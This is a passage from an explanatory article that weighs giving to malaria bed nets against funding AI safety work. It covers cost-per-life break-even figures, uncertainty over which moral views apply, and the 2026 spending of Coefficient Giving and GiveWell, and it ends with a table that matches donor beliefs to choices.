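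Choosing nets because their benefits are more certain may save fewer people on average, but it also lets donors find out what went wrong and correct it, as GiveWell did when surveys showed how quickly nets wear out. Coefficient Giving says GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops than many of the other areas Coefficient Giving funds.

### Will rich countries pay?

Governments can justify paying for AI safety purely to protect their own citizens, as Jones argues. By the usual cost-benefit test, the US government should keep paying long after a donor who counts only people alive now should have stopped. If it does, many projects that donors support today will get public money later, so the donors will only have made them happen sooner.

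Unlike AI safety work, malaria nets don't protect people in rich countries. Global aid is also falling faster than at any time on record, according to Coefficient Giving, which launched a $165 million fund in September 2026 to help poorer countries decide which health programmes to keep. Poor families can't replace the lost aid, so the case for leaving AI safety to rich governments while private donors give to health looks quite strong.

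The answer depends on whether governments act in their own interest. Chevalier's asteroid example suggests they may spend very little on extinction risks even when they should spend more. Starting AI safety work a few years earlier could also matter a great deal if AI becomes dangerous soon.

### Working on one cause and giving to another

Nanda's argument was mainly about careers, and a person's work and donations don't have to go to the same cause. Hazem's cautious inputs, limited to people now alive, imply that a safety researcher saves about 150 to 300 lives over 3.6 years. Saving as many by donating to bed nets would take roughly $200,000 to $400,000 a year. Few people can afford that, so on these inputs a good researcher may do more through AI safety work than through donations, even if bed nets are the better use of their money.

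High pay can reverse this. Safety staff at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Each year, someone who gave $1 million of that to bed nets would save 200 people, several times as many as Hazem's inputs imply their research would save.

Choosing AI safety grants also takes more knowledge than giving to GiveWell's charities. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) lists Founders Pledge as the only impact-focused evaluator of AI risk charities, although several grantmakers work in the field. A donor who knows a good project personally may do much better by funding it than the average grant does, but other donors will have to trust a fund.

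### When a donor is unsure who counts

So far the comparison has assumed that the donor is certain that only people now alive count, and few people are. Suppose a donor is 90% confident in that view and gives a 10% chance to one on which extinction is 100 times as bad as the deaths of people now alive. On average, extinction is then

**90% × 1 + 10% × 100 = 10.9**

times as bad as on the present-only view. If nets are equally valuable on both views, the break-even falls from 0.25 to about 0.023 basis points per $1 billion. The pessimistic figure for Open Philanthropy's last dollar, 0.05, would then favour AI safety, though Lewis's 0.01 still wouldn't. Even a 1% chance that extinction is 100 times as bad would halve the break-even.

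Grilo objects that people who count the long-term benefits of preventing extinction should also count those of health programmes. If saving children improves the distant future, the break-even falls by less. But it is hard to say how large that effect is, or even whether it is positive.

A more general worry about averaging is that the view with the biggest numbers determines the result. If extinction were a billion times as bad on the second view, even a one in a million chance that it is correct would multiply the stakes by about 1,000. A donor could avoid this by imagining a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets seats according to how likely the donor thinks it is to be true. The donor above could then give $900,000 of every $1 million to nets, saving about 180 people, and $100,000 to AI safety. Alexander thinks people who give to causes other than existential risk are more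 often doing something like this than calculating that the other cause is better.

Splitting the money is not the best choice on either view. The share given to AI safety would have saved another 20 people if spent on nets, which is what matters on the present-only view, while on the longtermist view all the money should have gone to AI safety. Splitting may still be reasonable for someone torn between the two views. It makes less sense for a donor who accepts the present-only view and is unsure only how effective AI safety work is, because that donor can fund whichever option looks better on average.

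### What the funders do

Coefficient Giving is putting at least $1 billion into each cause in 2026, but this does not mean it has found that the two save equal numbers of people per dollar. It tries to make the last dollar do as much good in one programme as in another within cause areas, but only sometimes across them. It also has to divide a limited budget between worldviews.

Coefficient Giving now wants health grants to save a year of healthy life for $100 or less. If AI killed everyone today, people now alive would lose about 320 billion years, so AI safety funding would roughly meet the same standard if each $1 billion cut the risk of that by about 0.31 basis points. Wiblin's guess for 2026 spending falls slightly short. This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving is making a mistake, because it counts more than the lives of people alive now when it funds AI safety.

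Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, has become more worried about AI. He spent most of his career there working on health and US policy, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. In his March 2026 letter, he says people who expected AGI soon have predicted recent progress much better than he did. The foundation's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly because more capable AI models had made experiments easier. Berger warned in March that total AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but the foundation has since planned a large increase.

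Coefficient Giving has also increased its health giving because of the same expectations about AI. If AI goes well, it may make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid, so Coefficient Giving thinks money set aside for health should be spent sooner. It gives more weight to a second reason: it expects much more money for such programmes in future. The assets of Good Ventures, its largest funder, grew by about half between the end of 2023 and Coefficient Giving's 2025 announcement.

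The foundation's leaders disagree about how valuable it is in itself to split its giving. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants as a modestly useful balance to the foundation's riskier ones. Otis Reid, who runs the health side, thinks the ordinary comparison of cost-effectiveness already accounts for this benefit. The foundation's largest grant, made jointly with GiveWell, is the $276 million for Congolese nets.

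GiveWell still evaluates health and poverty programs. Its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) sets two main goals for the year, to expand its research quickly and to fund as many of the best opportunities as it can, and neither is about AI safety. GiveWell expects to grant $1 billion this year and hopes eventually to direct several times that amount.

There seems to be no public breakdown of where people who made money at AI companies donate it. The OpenAI Foundation is putting some of its money into AI safety, but much of the other AI money is still in shares. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* warns that this money may not arrive, and that its owners may not follow effective giving principles if it does.

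Where that money goes will affect what a donor who counts only people alive now should do. If most of it goes to AI safety, the next dollar there will probably achieve less, and nets will look better by comparison. If most of it goes to health, GiveWell may have to fund less cost-effective programmes. Coefficient Giving's current health standard is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell's own minimum is six times. If GiveWell's minimum fell to 4.5 times, saving a life at that standard would cost about $15,000, and AI safety would break even at less than 0.09 basis points per $1 billion.

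### Beliefs that lead to each choice

The rows assume that only people alive now count, except where they say otherwise. They use nets at $5,000 per life.

| What the donor believes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Another $1 billion for AI safety removes less than 0.25 basis points of the risk to people now alive | Give to nets |
| It removes well over 2.5 basis points, and long odds are acceptable | Give to AI safety, even with strong priority for the poorest |
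| It removes somewhat more than 0.25, but the poorest deserve much more weight | Give to nets |
| Nobody can tell whether AI safety work lowers or raises the risk | Give to nets |
| The average grant is worse than nets, but a particular neglected project is much better | Give to that project |
| The donor's own research is valuable, but the next dollar for AI safety isn't | Work on AI safety and give to nets |
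| There is a 10% chance that extinction is 100 times as bad because of future people, and averaging across moral views is right | Give to AI safety if $1 billion removes more than about 0.023 basis points |
| The same 10% chance, but each moral view should control its own share | Split the money |
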